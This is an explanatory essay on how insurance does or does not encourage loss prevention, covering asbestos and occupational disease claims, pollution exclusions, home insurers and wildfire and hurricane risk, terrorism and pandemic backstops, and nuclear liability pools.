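In one study of six American cities, about 31% of adults had breathed dust at work, and their risk of poor lung function was about 1.5 times as high as other people's. These figures imply that about 13% of cases of poor lung function were attributable to dust at work, close to the study's own figure of 14%.

Suppose 30 patients all breathed dust at work, which raised their risk of illness to 1.5 times the usual level. About 20 of them would have fallen ill anyway and 10 are ill because of the dust, but no doctor can tell which 10. The chance that work caused any one patient's illness is therefore one in three. If a tribunal pays only when work was the more likely cause, no patient wins on the statistics alone, and the employer pays for none of the ten illnesses it caused. Asbestosis is a scarring of the lungs that only asbestos causes, which probably explains why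 so many more of its victims were paid. But a clear cause is not enough to secure payment, because only silica dust causes silicosis and almost none of those families collected.

The law and the passage of time also stop claims. *Issues in Asbestos Disease Compensation* (Spatz, 1986) describes state laws that barred claims from anyone who had left the job too long ago, set short deadlines, or excluded ordinary diseases such as lung cancer. Spatz, the safety director of a boilermakers' union, also looked at New Jersey, which had fewer such barriers after 1974. An asbestos factory in Paterson closed in 1954, and 87 of its former workers died of asbestos-related diseases between 1967 and 1976. Nine families claimed, and the company had to pay two of them. One widow won $34 a week, based on her husband's 1954 wages, after the company had spent seven years appealing. Interviews with families who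 did not claim suggested that not knowing they could be eligible held them back more than not knowing that asbestos caused the disease. Among insulation workers who had stayed in their trade and their union, the families of 26 out of 44 victims claimed.

Premiums based on past claims give employers less reason to prevent slow-developing diseases than sudden injuries. When a worker falls off a ladder, there are witnesses, a known employer and a medical bill from the same week, and the claim raises the employer's premium two years later. Cancer caused by workplace dust can appear twenty years after exposure, when the worker may have had five other employers. Even if he claims, the managers who decided not to buy ventilation have probably moved on.

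Families, health insurers and taxpayers pay the costs that employers avoid. In 2007, work injuries and illnesses cost the United States nearly $250 billion, of which workers' compensation covered 21%, according to UPI's *Taxpayers, worker pay for most work injury* (2012). Medicare and Medicaid, the public health programmes for older and poorer Americans, paid more than $12 billion of the medical bills.

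### Asbestos and the fire codes

Asbestos does not burn and insulates well, so builders packed it around boilers and pipes. By the mid-1980s, more than 21 million living Americans had had significant exposure to it at work, according to an estimate that Spatz cites. Fewer than one in 17 of them had made asbestos products, and the rest had installed, maintained or removed them.

Some fire rules accepted asbestos, and others in effect required it. Around 1900, many cities required theatres to hang a fireproof curtain across the stage, and asbestos curtains met the requirement, according to the design journal MAS Context. In *Engineering Standards as Collaborative Projects*, Maines traces a 1943 national standard that the insurance industry, fire protection organisations and the federal government wrote together. Eight of its nine approved ways to insulate hot equipment used asbestos, and builders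 could use the ninth on boilers and furnaces but not on hot pipes. Hundreds of building codes incorporated the standard between 1943 and 1991, and Maines concludes that the law in almost every American jurisdiction required pipe insulation to contain asbestos.

The codes required asbestos only in a limited sense. The standard was a table of clearances, the space to leave between a hot surface and anything that could burn. A builder who left enough space could presumably have left a pipe bare, but anyone who wanted to insulate a hot pipe and obey the code had to use asbestos. Maines's history also bears on who should pay for the harm, and Overlawyered, a blog critical of American litigation, welcomed it for that reason in *Rachel Maines on the evolution of asbestos guilt* (2015). The codes show that fire insurers helped to make a dangerous material hard to avoid because it reduced a loss that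 they paid for, but this does not excuse manufacturers who hid what they knew about the dust.

### What insurers knew

Life insurers were the first to act on the danger of asbestos because they paid when asbestos workers died young. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1918) published a study of dusty trades by Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at the insurer Prudential, who used the company's death records. He reported that American and Canadian life insurers generally turned asbestos workers away because they assumed the work was unhealthy.

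Refusing these workers protected the insurer but did nothing about the dust. Once a company had stopped covering asbestos workers, it had no financial reason to improve the factories. Metropolitan Life, another large insurer, did more by paying for studies of dust diseases and the salaries of some staff at the federal Public Health Service. The proceedings of the Home Office Life Underwriters Association (1957) still included talks on the health of asbestos workers.

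The insurers that knew about the harm from asbestos were mostly not the ones that would pay for the lawsuits. Until about 1950, most states required life, fire and accident insurance to be sold by separate companies. Fire insurers benefited from asbestos immediately, life insurers could decline to cover its victims, and liability insurers would not see the claims for decades.

The delay also misled researchers. Fleischer, Viles and colleagues (1946), in *A Health Survey of Pipe Covering Operations in Constructing Naval Vessels*, examined shipyard workers after an inspection of one yard found a few who seemed to have asbestosis. They judged the work relatively safe, although nearly all the men had done it for less than ten years and asbestosis usually takes at least fifteen to appear.

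### The bill

Workers' compensation kept employees from suing their own asbestos company, so lawyers looked for someone else to sue. PLUS (2025), an association for professional liability insurers, recounts that one lawyer brought malpractice claims against a doctor who had examined workers at Johns-Manville, the largest manufacturer, but realised that the doctor's insurance would soon run out. Workers' compensation did not stop insulation workers from suing the manufacturers whose products they used, because those manufacturers were not their employers. According to Abraham, an appeals court first allowed a claim for asbestos injuries in 1973. The plaintiff, Clarence Borel, had begun insulating pipes in Texas in 1936 and died before his case came to trial.

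Johns-Manville went bankrupt in 1982 with about 16,500 asbestos lawsuits against it. The RAND Corporation counted about 730,000 asbestos claimants by the end of 2002, and estimated that companies and their insurers had by then spent $70 billion on the litigation. Victims received less than half of this, and most of the rest went to lawyers on both sides. The rating agency AM Best has since put American insurers' eventual asbestos losses at about $100 billion.

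Insurers had charged little or nothing for the risk of asbestos disease when they sold the policies. Most were occurrence policies, which cover injuries that happen while the policy is in force, even if the claim comes later. Insurers then argued over when an asbestos injury happens. In 1981, a federal appeals court ruled that it happens continuously, so insurers could have to pay under every policy in force between a worker's first exposure and the appearance of his disease.

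### Why late harms are hard to price

Suppose a factory opens in 1950 and its workers breathe a harmful dust. Each year's exposure causes ten cancers 25 years later, and each cancer leads to a $100,000 claim, so a year of exposure costs $1 million. The insurer sells occurrence cover and sets the price from past claims. The factory has no cancer claims before 1975, so until then the insurer charges nothing for the dust, even though the 25 years of exposure it has covered will lead to $25 million in claims.

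In 1975, the owner installs ventilation that removes all the dust. Claims from the earlier years keep arriving at $1 million a year until 1999, and the premium rises just after the factory has become safe. A rival factory that opened in 1970 without ventilation looks harmless until 1995. Over that period, premiums based on past claims favor the rival over the owner who removed the dust.

Delay alone does not make a risk impossible to price. An insurer that knew about the dust in 1950 could have invested $233,000 at 6% that year to pay $1 million in 1975. But it would have had to know about the disease and guess what the courts would award 25 years later.

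The insurer would also have to charge more than its competitors. If one underwriter suspects the dust is dangerous and adds $233,000 to the price, the owner can go to another who does not. The second insurer will look more profitable for a generation, and its underwriter can collect bonuses and retire before the claims begin. Even an honest underwriter has little reason to investigate a danger if finding it would lose the customer.

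Lloyd's of London routinely passed losses on to later investors. Investors backed a group called a syndicate for one year at a time. After about three years, the syndicate usually closed its books by paying a later syndicate to take over any remaining claims. If the payment was too small, the newer investors bore the difference. Lloyd's lost about £8 billion between 1988 and 1992, partly on old American policies that covered asbestos and pollution. In 1996 it moved its old liabilities into a separate company.

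Claims-made policies, where coverage depends on the date of the claim, solve much of the insurer's problem but do less for safety. The table compares the two kinds of policy for a worker who breathes dust in 1955 and sues in 1980.

| | Occurrence policy | Claims-made policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays in 1980 | The insurer of 1955, perhaps with later ones | The insurer of 1980, unless it excluded earlier exposure |
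| What the paying insurer knew when it set the price | Almost nothing about the disease | Roughly how many claims were arriving |
| Its reason to reduce dust when it sold the policy | Strong, had it known | Weak, since the exposure was already over |

Claims-made contracts usually last a year, and the insurer can exclude a dust disease at the next renewal once claims begin. It therefore has less reason to care about dust exposure today than it would if it expected to keep the customer for decades.

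### Pollution and the exclusions of the 1980s

In 1966, American insurers rewrote their standard general liability policy to cover gradual as well as sudden harm, as long as the policyholder neither expected nor intended it. They did not have toxic waste in mind. In 1970, they began to exclude pollution unless the release was "sudden and accidental".

In 1980, Congress passed the Superfund law, which made companies pay to clean up old waste sites. A company could be liable even if its dumping had been legal at the time, and sometimes for the whole cost of a site that many others had used. Companies then claimed on insurance policies they had bought decades earlier.

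Judges disagreed about whether "sudden" meant abrupt or only unexpected. The second reading covered slow leaks that the owner had not noticed. New Jersey's highest court ruled against insurers in 1993 partly because they had assured state regulators in 1970 that the new clause merely clarified existing cover. These disputes were expensive. RAND found that 88% of what insurers spent on Superfund claims in 1989 went on legal and other transaction costs.

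By 1986, insurers had replaced the disputed clause with the "absolute" exclusion, which removed almost all pollution from general liability cover. Logue notes that Abraham had just coined the phrase "surrogate regulation" for the role liability insurers were acquiring in policing toxic and environmental risks. The exclusion left general liability insurers with no financial reason to take on that role.

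Insurers had a fair complaint, because nobody could have priced a policy in 1955 for a law that Congress passed in 1980. The neglect that followed resulted partly from the change in the law. Specialist insurers later sold separate pollution cover, and private insurers rewarded prevention at Michigan's petrol stations, where federal rules required owners to check for leaks. A company without such a policy had only fines and the risk to its own assets to encourage it to take care.

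### Did regulators act any sooner?

Defenders of insurers can reply that government regulators missed late harms too, and the history of asbestos gives them considerable support. Merewether and Price (1930) reported to the British government on the health of asbestos workers, and Parliament received their findings. In the United States, Pennsylvania's labour department published *Asbestosis* (Fulton 1935), on factory dust and its effects on workers. Yet the federal government insulated its warships with asbestos in the Second World War and set no general limit on asbestos dust at work until 1971. The Environmental Protection Agency tried to ban most uses in 1989, but a court overturned most of the ban in 1991, and the agency did not ban the last type still in use until 2024.

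The British government took longer to recognise some asbestos diseases as industrial diseases than others. *Protecting the Workers*, a history of the country's medical board and the asbestos industry, dates recognition of asbestosis to seven years after doctors discovered it (1924 to 1931), mesothelioma to six (1960 to 1966) and lung cancer to thirty (1955 to 1985). Mesothelioma has hardly any cause other than asbestos, but smoking also causes lung cancer, so officials, like insurers and courts, had difficulty deciding which lung cancer cases to blame on work.

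The reply is weaker as a defence of insurers. Britain introduced rules on dust in asbestos factories in 1931, four decades before American liability insurers had lost any significant money on the material. An agency can limit dust based on the number of deaths, without showing which deaths each employer caused. Insurers also had information about the danger, since life insurers were already avoiding asbestos workers in 1918. Regulators had the authority to act on such knowledge but often did not, while the insurers who wrote the fire codes had a financial reason to favour asbestos.

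Lawsuits did eventually help reduce asbestos use. American use peaked in 1973 and had fallen by about 95% by 1990, without a complete ban. Federal dust limits and the fear of liability both contributed, and their effects are hard to separate. Once a late harm is known and victims are suing, the prospect of more claims can change what companies sell, but too late for people already exposed.

When a harm is spread too thinly for lawsuits, regulators have a clearer advantage. Cars that burned leaded petrol put lead into the air that everyone breathed, but no driver received a claim for it, so car insurers had no reason to charge drivers more for using leaded petrol. The US federal government began phasing out lead in petrol in the 1970s. Between the late 1970s and about 1990, the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78%.

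## Why have home insurers done little to reduce climate risk?

Unlike leaded petrol, which cost car insurers nothing, storms and wildfires cost home insurers billions of dollars. A warming climate is making many of these losses worse, and insurers use detailed computer models to predict them. Even so, *Collective Coverage* (Schwarcz, 2026) finds that American home insurers have mostly disappointed people who expected these losses to push them to make houses and towns safer.

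### Discounts too small to matter

Owners can make a house less likely to burn by fitting a fire-resistant roof and vents that keep out embers, and by clearing plants and other fuel from around the walls. In August 2023, only 14 of the 102 insurers selling regulated home policies in California gave a discount for such work, and 15 gave one for work by a whole community. Large companies were probably among those offering discounts, because state officials had said ten months earlier that insurers with 40% of the market did so. But California had already begun to require discounts, so some of the 14 may not have offered them voluntarily.

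The discounts were also tiny. State Farm took 0.1% off the premium for fire-resistant windows, which is $3 on a $3,000 policy. Farmers estimated that owners in high-risk areas who did everything it recommended would save $42 to $75 a year. If the work cost $5,000, they would need at least 67 years to recover the money. Farmers also proposed charging owners about $125 every three years to inspect the work, which would have used up all of the smaller discount, but regulators made the company pay for the inspections. Travelers has since announced larger discounts, in spring 2026, as it expanded in California, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Momentum continues to build under Insurance Commissioner Ricardo Lara's Sustainable Insurance Strategy* (2026).

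### Why insurers do not prevent losses they can see

Schwarcz gives three main reasons. The first is short contracts, which he and Abraham had earlier listed among the obstacles to prevention. An insurer that pays $2,000 towards a stronger roof to cut expected claims by $400 a year must keep the customer for five years to recover the money, but home policies last only one year. Second, some precautions need repeated checks. Brush grows back, so it is harder to monitor than a roof or the factory's sprinklers. Third, insurers often rely on a cheap substitute for checking, such as the owner's credit score, which may predict claims but does not get brush cleared.

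Individual homeowners also often cannot take the most effective precautions. Towns and public agencies carry out controlled burns, build levees and enforce building codes. Several studies estimate that thinning forests and burning undergrowth could cut insurers' wildfire losses by 40% to 60% in many regions. Suppose this work would cost $200,000 a year around one town and save the town's insurers $500,000 a year in total. An insurer with 8% of the homes would save $40,000 a year, so it would not pay for the work alone.

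Fire insurers solved this problem after 1904 by paying jointly for engineers to inspect cities. Home insurers similarly share the cost of the Insurance Institute for Business & Home Safety (IBHS), which tests building methods at a research centre that cost about $40 million. Its member companies have also lobbied for stricter building codes. This jointly funded work is the best that home insurers have done on climate risk.

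Greenhouse gases present the same problem on a much larger scale. An insurer that refused to cover an oil field would see no change in its own storm claims. In 2021, several global insurers formed an alliance and promised to cut the emissions of the businesses they insured to net zero by 2050. No American company was a prominent member, and most members left in 2023 after Republican state attorneys general accused the alliance of illegal collusion.

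Schwarcz's last reason concerns homeowners. From 2018 to 2022, average premiums in the fifth of US ZIP codes with the highest expected climate losses were 82% higher than in the lowest fifth. Yet house prices have risen quickly in exposed cities such as Miami and Tampa. Many buyers assume they can always renew their insurance at a similar price, and many wrongly think it covers floods. Others understand the danger but cannot afford a new roof.

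An insurer that can predict a loss accurately may have less reason to prevent it, because it can charge for the risk, raise hurricane deductibles, or stop selling policies in the area.

### Leaving, and moving to lighter rules

State Farm stopped selling new home policies in California in 2023, and the next year it said it would not renew 30,000 others. Refusing to renew a policy protects the insurer but leaves the house as flammable as before. Refusals can still reduce risk if they discourage people from building in dangerous places. State-backed insurers of last resort weaken that effect by covering the homes that private companies refuse, and the number of policies they hold has roughly doubled in five years.

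States control the prices of ordinary insurers, but surplus lines insurers, which exist to cover unusual risks, can charge what they like. An insurer that thinks the permitted price is too low can therefore move its riskiest business to a surplus lines company. Allstate stopped selling new home policies in California, while its subsidiary North Light sells them there as surplus lines. California recorded about 64,000 surplus lines transactions for homes in 2023 and 219,000 in 2024. Outside New Jersey, no guaranty fund pays surplus lines customers' claims if their insurer fails.

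In Florida, small local companies that depend heavily on reinsurance have replaced many national ones. After Hurricane Ian, Florida and Louisiana together borrowed $1.3 billion because over a dozen insurers had failed and left claims unpaid. Other policyholders are repaying the debt through surcharges that can last a decade or more. Companies that withdrew or split off their risky business limited their own losses, but this left the region with weaker insurers and did not make its houses safer.

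Other public rules encourage prevention. The federal flood insurance programme covers homes only in communities that adopt minimum building rules, and it cuts premiums by up to 45% in communities that do more. The programme can reward a whole town because it does not share the benefit with competitors. Only about 5% of the communities in the programme have joined the discount scheme, though they include many of the largest and most exposed.

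The law also affects whether insurers can make other companies more careful. Insurers that had paid claims from Californian wildfires in 2017 and 2018 won an $11 billion settlement from the electricity company PG&E, which they accused of neglecting its equipment and the vegetation around it. Utilities that may have to pay for such fires have a reason to maintain their lines. Florida passed a law in 2023 that blocked similar claims against its largest utility over Hurricane Irma.

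### What Alabama did

The strongest evidence that insurance can make homes safer comes from Alabama. IBHS designed a building standard called FORTIFIED. Its basic level, Roof, requires stronger nails, firmly fixed roof edges and a seal that keeps rain out of the roof deck. The top level, Gold, adds wind-resistant doors and windows and stronger connections from the roof down to the foundation. A trained evaluator must inspect each house, and IBHS checks the evidence.

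Since 2009, Alabama has required insurers to give discounts for FORTIFIED houses, currently 20% to 50% of the part of the premium that covers wind. In 2016 it began paying homeowners up to $10,000 towards a new roof, which costs about $13,000 on average. By 2025 Alabama had more than 53,000 FORTIFIED houses. The state had paid towards only about 8,700 of them, but those grants gave contractors a reason to learn the method.

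Hurricane Sally tested the standard in September 2020. (Crawford and Goh date the storm to 2004, the year of Hurricane Ivan.) The Alabama Department of Insurance and the Center for Risk and Insurance Research (2025), in *Performance of IBHS FORTIFIED Home Construction in Hurricane Sally*, used records of 40,195 policies near the coast, which the state had ordered insurers to provide. They excluded 7,685 houses built or re-roofed under similar local codes and compared the FORTIFIED houses with the remaining houses in three ways.

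The researchers started with all claims. They then left out claims for fallen trees, which made up almost half the total and which the FORTIFIED standard does not aim to prevent. Finally, they compared each FORTIFIED house with the nearest ordinary house within a quarter of a mile, so that both had faced almost the same wind and rain.

| Comparison | Level | Ordinary houses with a claim | FORTIFIED houses with a claim | Reduction in loss ratio (claims ÷ premiums) |
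|---|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | Roof | 26% | 12% | 55% |
| All claims | Gold | 26% | 8% | 62% |
| Without fallen trees | Roof | 16% | 5% | 69% |
| Without fallen trees | Gold | 16% | 6% | 51% |
| Nearest neighbours, without fallen trees | Roof | 18% | 5% | 72% |
| Nearest neighbours, without fallen trees | Gold | 24% | 6% | 67% |

FORTIFIED houses had claims at least 55% less often, and their loss ratio was at least 51% lower even though their owners paid discounted premiums. The researchers estimated that insurers would have saved $112 million of the $149 million they paid if every ordinary house had met the Gold standard.

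Some of the difference may come from roof age. Builders had been putting up FORTIFIED houses for only about a decade, and a new ordinary roof would probably also have done better than an old one. The researchers left the effect of roof age to later reports. Houses built under similar local codes are a better comparison because their roofs were also recent. FORTIFIED Roof houses did at least 50% better than those built to the equivalent code, but at the Gold level the two performed about the same. The researchers credit the stricter inspections, though owners who seek a certificate may also look after their houses better. The state department helped produce this study of its own programme, with technical support from IBHS.

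Schwarcz takes Alabama's success as a sign that insurers fail to reward precautions that are clearly worth the money. The precautions probably are worth it for owners and insurers combined, but evidence from one storm is not enough to show whether insurers recover the cost of the discounts. In the neighbour comparison, Gold owners paid about $960 a year less in premiums, and their claims were about $3,960 lower. If only storms like Sally produced such savings, an insurer would need one every four years to break even. Smaller storms also produce savings, though some of these houses would have been cheaper to insure anyway. Still, it is easy to see why insurers did not offer such discounts until the state required them to.

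Florida also ordered larger discounts, with much less effect on safety. About 20% of homeowners had an inspection to claim a discount, but only about 2% strengthened their houses. The others got credit for features their houses already had, so insurers collected much less in premiums for almost the same risk. Alabama tied its discounts to a new certificate and helped some owners pay for the work.

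### An insurer returns to Paradise

In 2018, a wildfire destroyed more than 90% of Paradise, California, and insurers became reluctant to cover rebuilt homes. The town council worked with IBHS to write the institute's wildfire standard into local law, including a five-foot strip around each house with nothing flammable in it. In January 2025, Mercury became the first major insurer to sell new home policies there since the fire.

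By August 2025, however, Mercury had issued only 50 policies and planned another 200, in a town that had rebuilt about 2,600 homes. Mercury also returned a month after California finished a wider reform meant to bring insurers back, so either the reform or the town's standard may have persuaded it.

The reform seems to be helping the supply of insurance. According to the California Department of Insurance (2026), nine insurance groups had committed to stay and grow by May 2026 while seeking rate increases, most of them 6.9% or less. The state's insurer of last resort added about 16,000 home policies in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 35,000 to 50,000 a quarter from 2024 to September 2025. These figures show that more companies are willing to insure Californian homes, not that the homes are safer. The department says it is now turning to making homes safer, and cites a study which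 found that rebuilding Los Angeles to the IBHS wildfire standard would cut average annual losses by more than 30%.

### Could a town buy insurance together?

Schwarcz proposes letting towns negotiate home insurance for their residents, much as American employers do for health insurance. In his example, an insurer offers $500,000 of cover for a basic premium of $1,000 a year if the town meets IBHS standards for wildfire. Owners who keep the area around their houses clear pay $100 less, and the town checks that they do. Residents could still buy insurance elsewhere.

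From the mid-1950s onwards, insurance agents who feared losing commissions persuaded about twenty states to ban most group property insurance. Regulators elsewhere sometimes treat group prices as unfair discrimination, because two equally risky owners could pay different amounts. A more serious worry is that insurers might offer the best terms to rich, white towns, since they once used neighbourhoods as a stand-in for race. Schwarcz proposes that regulators require insurers to justify each group's price by the safety work the group has done.

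Group cover would help most with work that benefits a whole town. If half the homes in the earlier example joined, their insurer would save $250,000 a year from thinning the forest, more than the work costs. But the insurer would also have far more to lose in one fire. Half the homes in a town of 5,000 would bring in $2.5 million a year in premiums, while a fire like the one in Paradise could cost the insurer more than $1.1 billion. Fire insurers learned long ago to avoid insuring so many homes in one place. Schwarcz sensibly suggests spreading the risk over many towns and buying reinsurance, but reinsurance would also weaken the insurer's incentive to prevent fires.

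The plan does less about short contracts, because the insurer could still refuse to renew individual policies each year. Schwarcz suggests that the insurer might invest $100,000 in the town's safety work at the start, which would give it a reason to stay. But that is 4% of one year's premiums in this example, and an insurer frightened by a bad fire season would probably give up the money and leave.

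He argues that repealing the bans would do little harm even if few towns took part, which is a good reason to let them try. Alabama's approach has better evidence, but it suits hurricanes, because a strong roof protects a house whatever the neighbours do. Wildfire often spreads from one house to the next, so an owner who clears the brush still depends on the neighbours to clear theirs. A town can require every owner to do so without waiting for an insurer, as Paradise did.

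## What happens when a loss is too large for insurers to carry?

An insurer that fears losing a whole town to wildfire can leave the town or pass part of the risk to reinsurers. Some losses would strain reinsurers too, and insurers have often recognized these dangers only after paying for a disaster. They cover a danger for years without charging for it, exclude it from ordinary policies after a disaster, and then sell small amounts of special cover at high prices. Businesses that need more cover complain, and the government may agree to carry part of the risk. American terrorism cover went through all of these stages, and cyber war exclusions followed the early ones.

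### Terrorism after 2001

Before September 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in standard commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks of 11 September did about $80 billion of damage. Insurers bore $32.5 billion of it, more than for any earlier event. They and their reinsurers then excluded terrorism or charged far more for it. Trout cites O'Hare Airport in Chicago, which had paid $125,000 a year for $750 million of cover. After the attacks, insurers offered it $150 million of cover for $6.9 million a year, more than 275 times the earlier price per dollar of cover.

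Leaving aside insurers' costs and profits, the old price was right if terrorists caused a full loss once in 6,000 years, and the new price if they did so once in 22 years. The danger had not changed that much in a few months, but insurers had gone from ignoring it to fearing it.

American insurers had been warned about the risk of large terrorism losses. After bombings by the Irish Republican Army, insurers in Britain stopped offering full terrorism cover for commercial buildings, and in 1993 the government backed a special reinsurer to restore it. That same year, a bomb exploded under the World Trade Center in New York. Trout finds it curious that these attacks, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars, hardly changed what American insurers did.

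In 2002, Congress required insurers to offer terrorism cover to commercial customers and promised to share the losses. Under the current terms, the federal backstop applies once an attack causes more than $200 million of insured losses. Each insurer first pays claims equal to 20% of its yearly premiums in the lines of business the programme covers. It then pays 20% of the rest, and the government pays 80%, until total losses reach $100 billion. An insurer with $1 billion of these premiums and $700 million of claims would pay $300 million, and the government would pay $400 million.

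The government charges nothing in advance for this promise. After an attack, it can recover money through a surcharge on commercial policyholders, but the surcharge does not depend on how well they protected their buildings. A precaution that cut the insurer's claims by $10 million would have saved the insurer only $2 million. Trout cites research that compared the American programme with those of other developed countries and found evidence that the American one makes insurers less careful.

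He still thinks the backstop may be better than none. Governments usually help after a disaster, whatever they said beforehand, and firms that expect a rescue have less reason to take care. Economists call this charity hazard. An explicit backstop at least settles how much insurers must pay first, and the American one led them to resume selling cover they had withdrawn.

### One pandemic, two kinds of insurance

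Life insurers came through COVID-19 fairly well. They plan for epidemics, and European rules count pandemic deaths when setting how much capital insurers must hold. Business interruption insurers did much worse. Their policies replace a firm's lost income when it has to stop work, typically after a fire, and the premiums did not account for months of lockdown. Lloyd's of London alone expected to pay about £6 billion in COVID-19 claims of all kinds for 2020.

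Some insurers thought they had excluded pandemics, but Britain's Supreme Court ruled largely in favour of policyholders in January 2021. Most American courts sided with insurers, usually because a virus does not physically damage a building. Many American policies also contained a virus exclusion that the industry had introduced in 2006, after the SARS outbreak. Trout treats pandemic closures as a danger that insurers had not considered, which fits the British insurers better than the American ones.

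Lockdowns are hard to insure, even for a company that expects them, because they close nearly every restaurant in the same week. Some members of Congress proposed a pandemic backstop modelled on the terrorism programme, but it did not pass. The government instead lent businesses about $800 billion and forgave most of the loans. It had not charged them beforehand or asked them to take precautions.

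### Who would pay for a nuclear accident?

Insurers were wary of nuclear power before it had caused any disaster. American law did not allow private companies to build reactors for commercial use until 1954, and power companies then hesitated to build them without insurance. Insurers formed pools, in which many companies each took a share of the same risk, and offered up to $60 million of cover. This was an unprecedented sum, but a severe accident could cost far more.

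Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. According to Doane (2021), in *United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2021 Report to Congress*, the act was meant to make sure there was money for victims and to remove a deterrent to private investment. The government promised $500 million on top of the private insurance, and the law capped the industry's liability at the combined total.

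The law requires owners of large reactors to buy the most cover available from private insurers "at reasonable cost and on reasonable terms". The amount insurers are willing to sell therefore sets the legal minimum. InsuranceNewsNet's *NRC issues final rule to increase maximum amount of primary nuclear liability* reports that in 2016, when the requirement was $375 million, the insurance pool told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, that it would sell more, and the NRC raised the requirement to match. The requirement is now $500 million per site, which is less in real terms than the 1957 amount of $60 million, worth nearly $700 million today.

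Congress has since replaced the government's promise with a charge on the industry. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, if an accident costs more than $500 million, the owner of every large reactor in the country must pay up to about $158 million per reactor. A court can add another 5%. With 95 reactors contributing, these payments and the first $500 million provide just over $16 billion. Owners owe the payments only after an accident, and a speaker in the US Senate's *Senate Hearing 107-666* asked how to ensure that they would have the money. If costs exceed the total, Congress has committed only to deciding whether more relief is needed.

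The table divides the cost of a hypothetical accident that causes $50 billion of harm outside the plant, assuming every owner pays in full.

| Who pays | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | $0.5 billion | 1% |
| Owner of the damaged reactor | $0.17 billion | 0.3% |
| Owners of the other 94 reactors | $15.6 billion | 31% |
| Victims, or taxpayers if Congress helps | $33.7 billion | 67% |

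Suppose such an accident has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening at one reactor each year. Halving that chance would save society an average of $2.5 million a year, the other reactor owners about $780,000 and the insurers $25,000. The other owners would gain about thirty times as much as the insurers from making that reactor safer.

Residents cannot fill the gap with their own insurance, because ordinary American property policies exclude nuclear accidents.

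### What the insurers' engineers do

The pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), is the only one that sells nuclear liability cover in the United States. It employs nuclear engineers, who inspect plants, recommend changes and help set prices. After an inspection, ANI gives the site an engineering rating, which can add a surcharge to the site's premium.

The ratings seem to reflect actual safety. John Gudgel found that they tend to agree with the NRC's reports and with a safety index that the nuclear industry usually keeps private. His *Insurance and the public–private management of risk* (2023) also presents evidence of a relationship between premiums and safety.

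Still, the price alone is unlikely to make owners more careful. A site with one reactor pays an average of $1.1 million a year for its liability cover. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling power at $40 per megawatt-hour earns nearly that much in a day, so an owner that closed for two days to fix a fault would lose more than a year's premium. ANI has more influence through its power to refuse cover, because a plant must have insurance to operate. Even so, customers do not always act quickly on its advice. A federal inspector general once recommended that managers finish dealing with long-standing recommendations from ANI.

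The NRC has much stronger powers. It licenses every plant, keeps inspectors on site, and can fine an owner or shut a reactor down. American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety* describes ANI's inspections as a supplement to those of the NRC and the industry's own inspectorate. ANI consults both to avoid duplicating their work.

Nuclear insurers also work on smaller losses. Forbes (1980), in *Role of American Nuclear Insurers in Reducing Occupational Radiation Exposure*, explained that the insurance pools had been designed for major accidents, but that claims over workers' routine exposure to radiation were becoming "a more realistic pathway for a loss". The engineers therefore inspected how plants protected their staff. This was useful, but it suggests that even specialist catastrophe insurers direct some of their effort towards smaller claims that they expect to pay.

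### After Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misread their instruments and reduced the emergency cooling. A similar valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier, but they had not been taught what was learned from it. The plant was insured, and the accident came partly from poor training, which is harder for an insurer to see than an old fuel tank.

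The liability insurance worked well for people who had to leave their homes. Adjusters advanced them money for living expenses, and some families returned what they did not spend. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. A $20 million settlement in 1981 compensated people and businesses within 25 miles for economic harm, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *In Quake’s Wake, Revelations About Nuclear Insurance*. About 2,000 residents also sued over illnesses they blamed on radiation, but the courts found too little evidence that radiation was the cause. By the time the last case ended in 2003, insurers had paid about $71 million, including legal costs.

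Cleaning up the reactor cost far more, about $1 billion, and the owner had only about $300 million of property insurance. The NRC now requires at least $1.06 billion of cover for stabilizing and decontaminating a damaged plant. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) sells it. NEIL is a mutual insurer that power companies founded in 1980, so its owners would share the cost of a badly run member's accident. A meltdown that hardly harmed the neighbours, as at Three Mile Island, could cost NEIL much more than it would cost the liability insurers.

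The nuclear power industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. INPO sends experienced operators to inspect one another's plants and shares lessons from accidents and near misses. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, thinks power companies created it because they suddenly realized that the Price-Anderson Act made them one another's insurers. He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insured.

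Shared liability probably matters more now than it did in 1979, when an owner owed at most $5 million per reactor for an accident at somebody else's plant. Congress raised the limit to $63 million in 1988. NEI Insight (1999) reported a broader explanation from Bill Lee, the president of Duke Power, who said that power companies had realized they were "all held hostage by the performance of the weakest among us". Another meltdown could have turned the public and the government against every reactor, including the safe ones.

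INPO has a good reputation. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees described it as a surprising success for self-regulation. The economists Wolak and Taylor credit it with comprehensive monitoring and strong incentives to reduce risk, but warn that changes in the electricity industry may require changes to the system.

American commercial reactors have not had another meltdown since the 1979 accident. It is hard to say why, because the NRC also tightened its rules on training, control rooms and emergency plans. Those rules applied to every American plant, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. But ANI's predecessors were already inspecting plants before the accident, while INPO, NEIL and the stricter federal rules came afterwards, so the improvement probably owes more to the regulator and to power companies watching one another than to the liability insurers.

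### The case that insurers work hardest on catastrophes

Trout makes the strongest argument against the view that insurers neglect catastrophes. He works for a company that insures AI, so he has a stake in the answer, although the company did not fund the research.

When insurers enter a new market where the possible losses are small, they can sell limited cover at a rough price and correct it as claims arrive. They may undercharge at first to gain customers and collect data sooner. An insurer with $500 million at stake in a single reactor cannot correct its price this way, because the first claim could come after decades and be for the whole amount. It has to work out in advance how an accident might happen, and then check whether the customer is preventing it.

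An insurer with few customers can more easily afford such checks. Suppose one insurer covers a reactor for $500 million and another covers 1,000 houses for $500,000 each. If each spends $100,000 on inspections, the first can send a team of engineers to the plant, while the second can spend $100 on each house.

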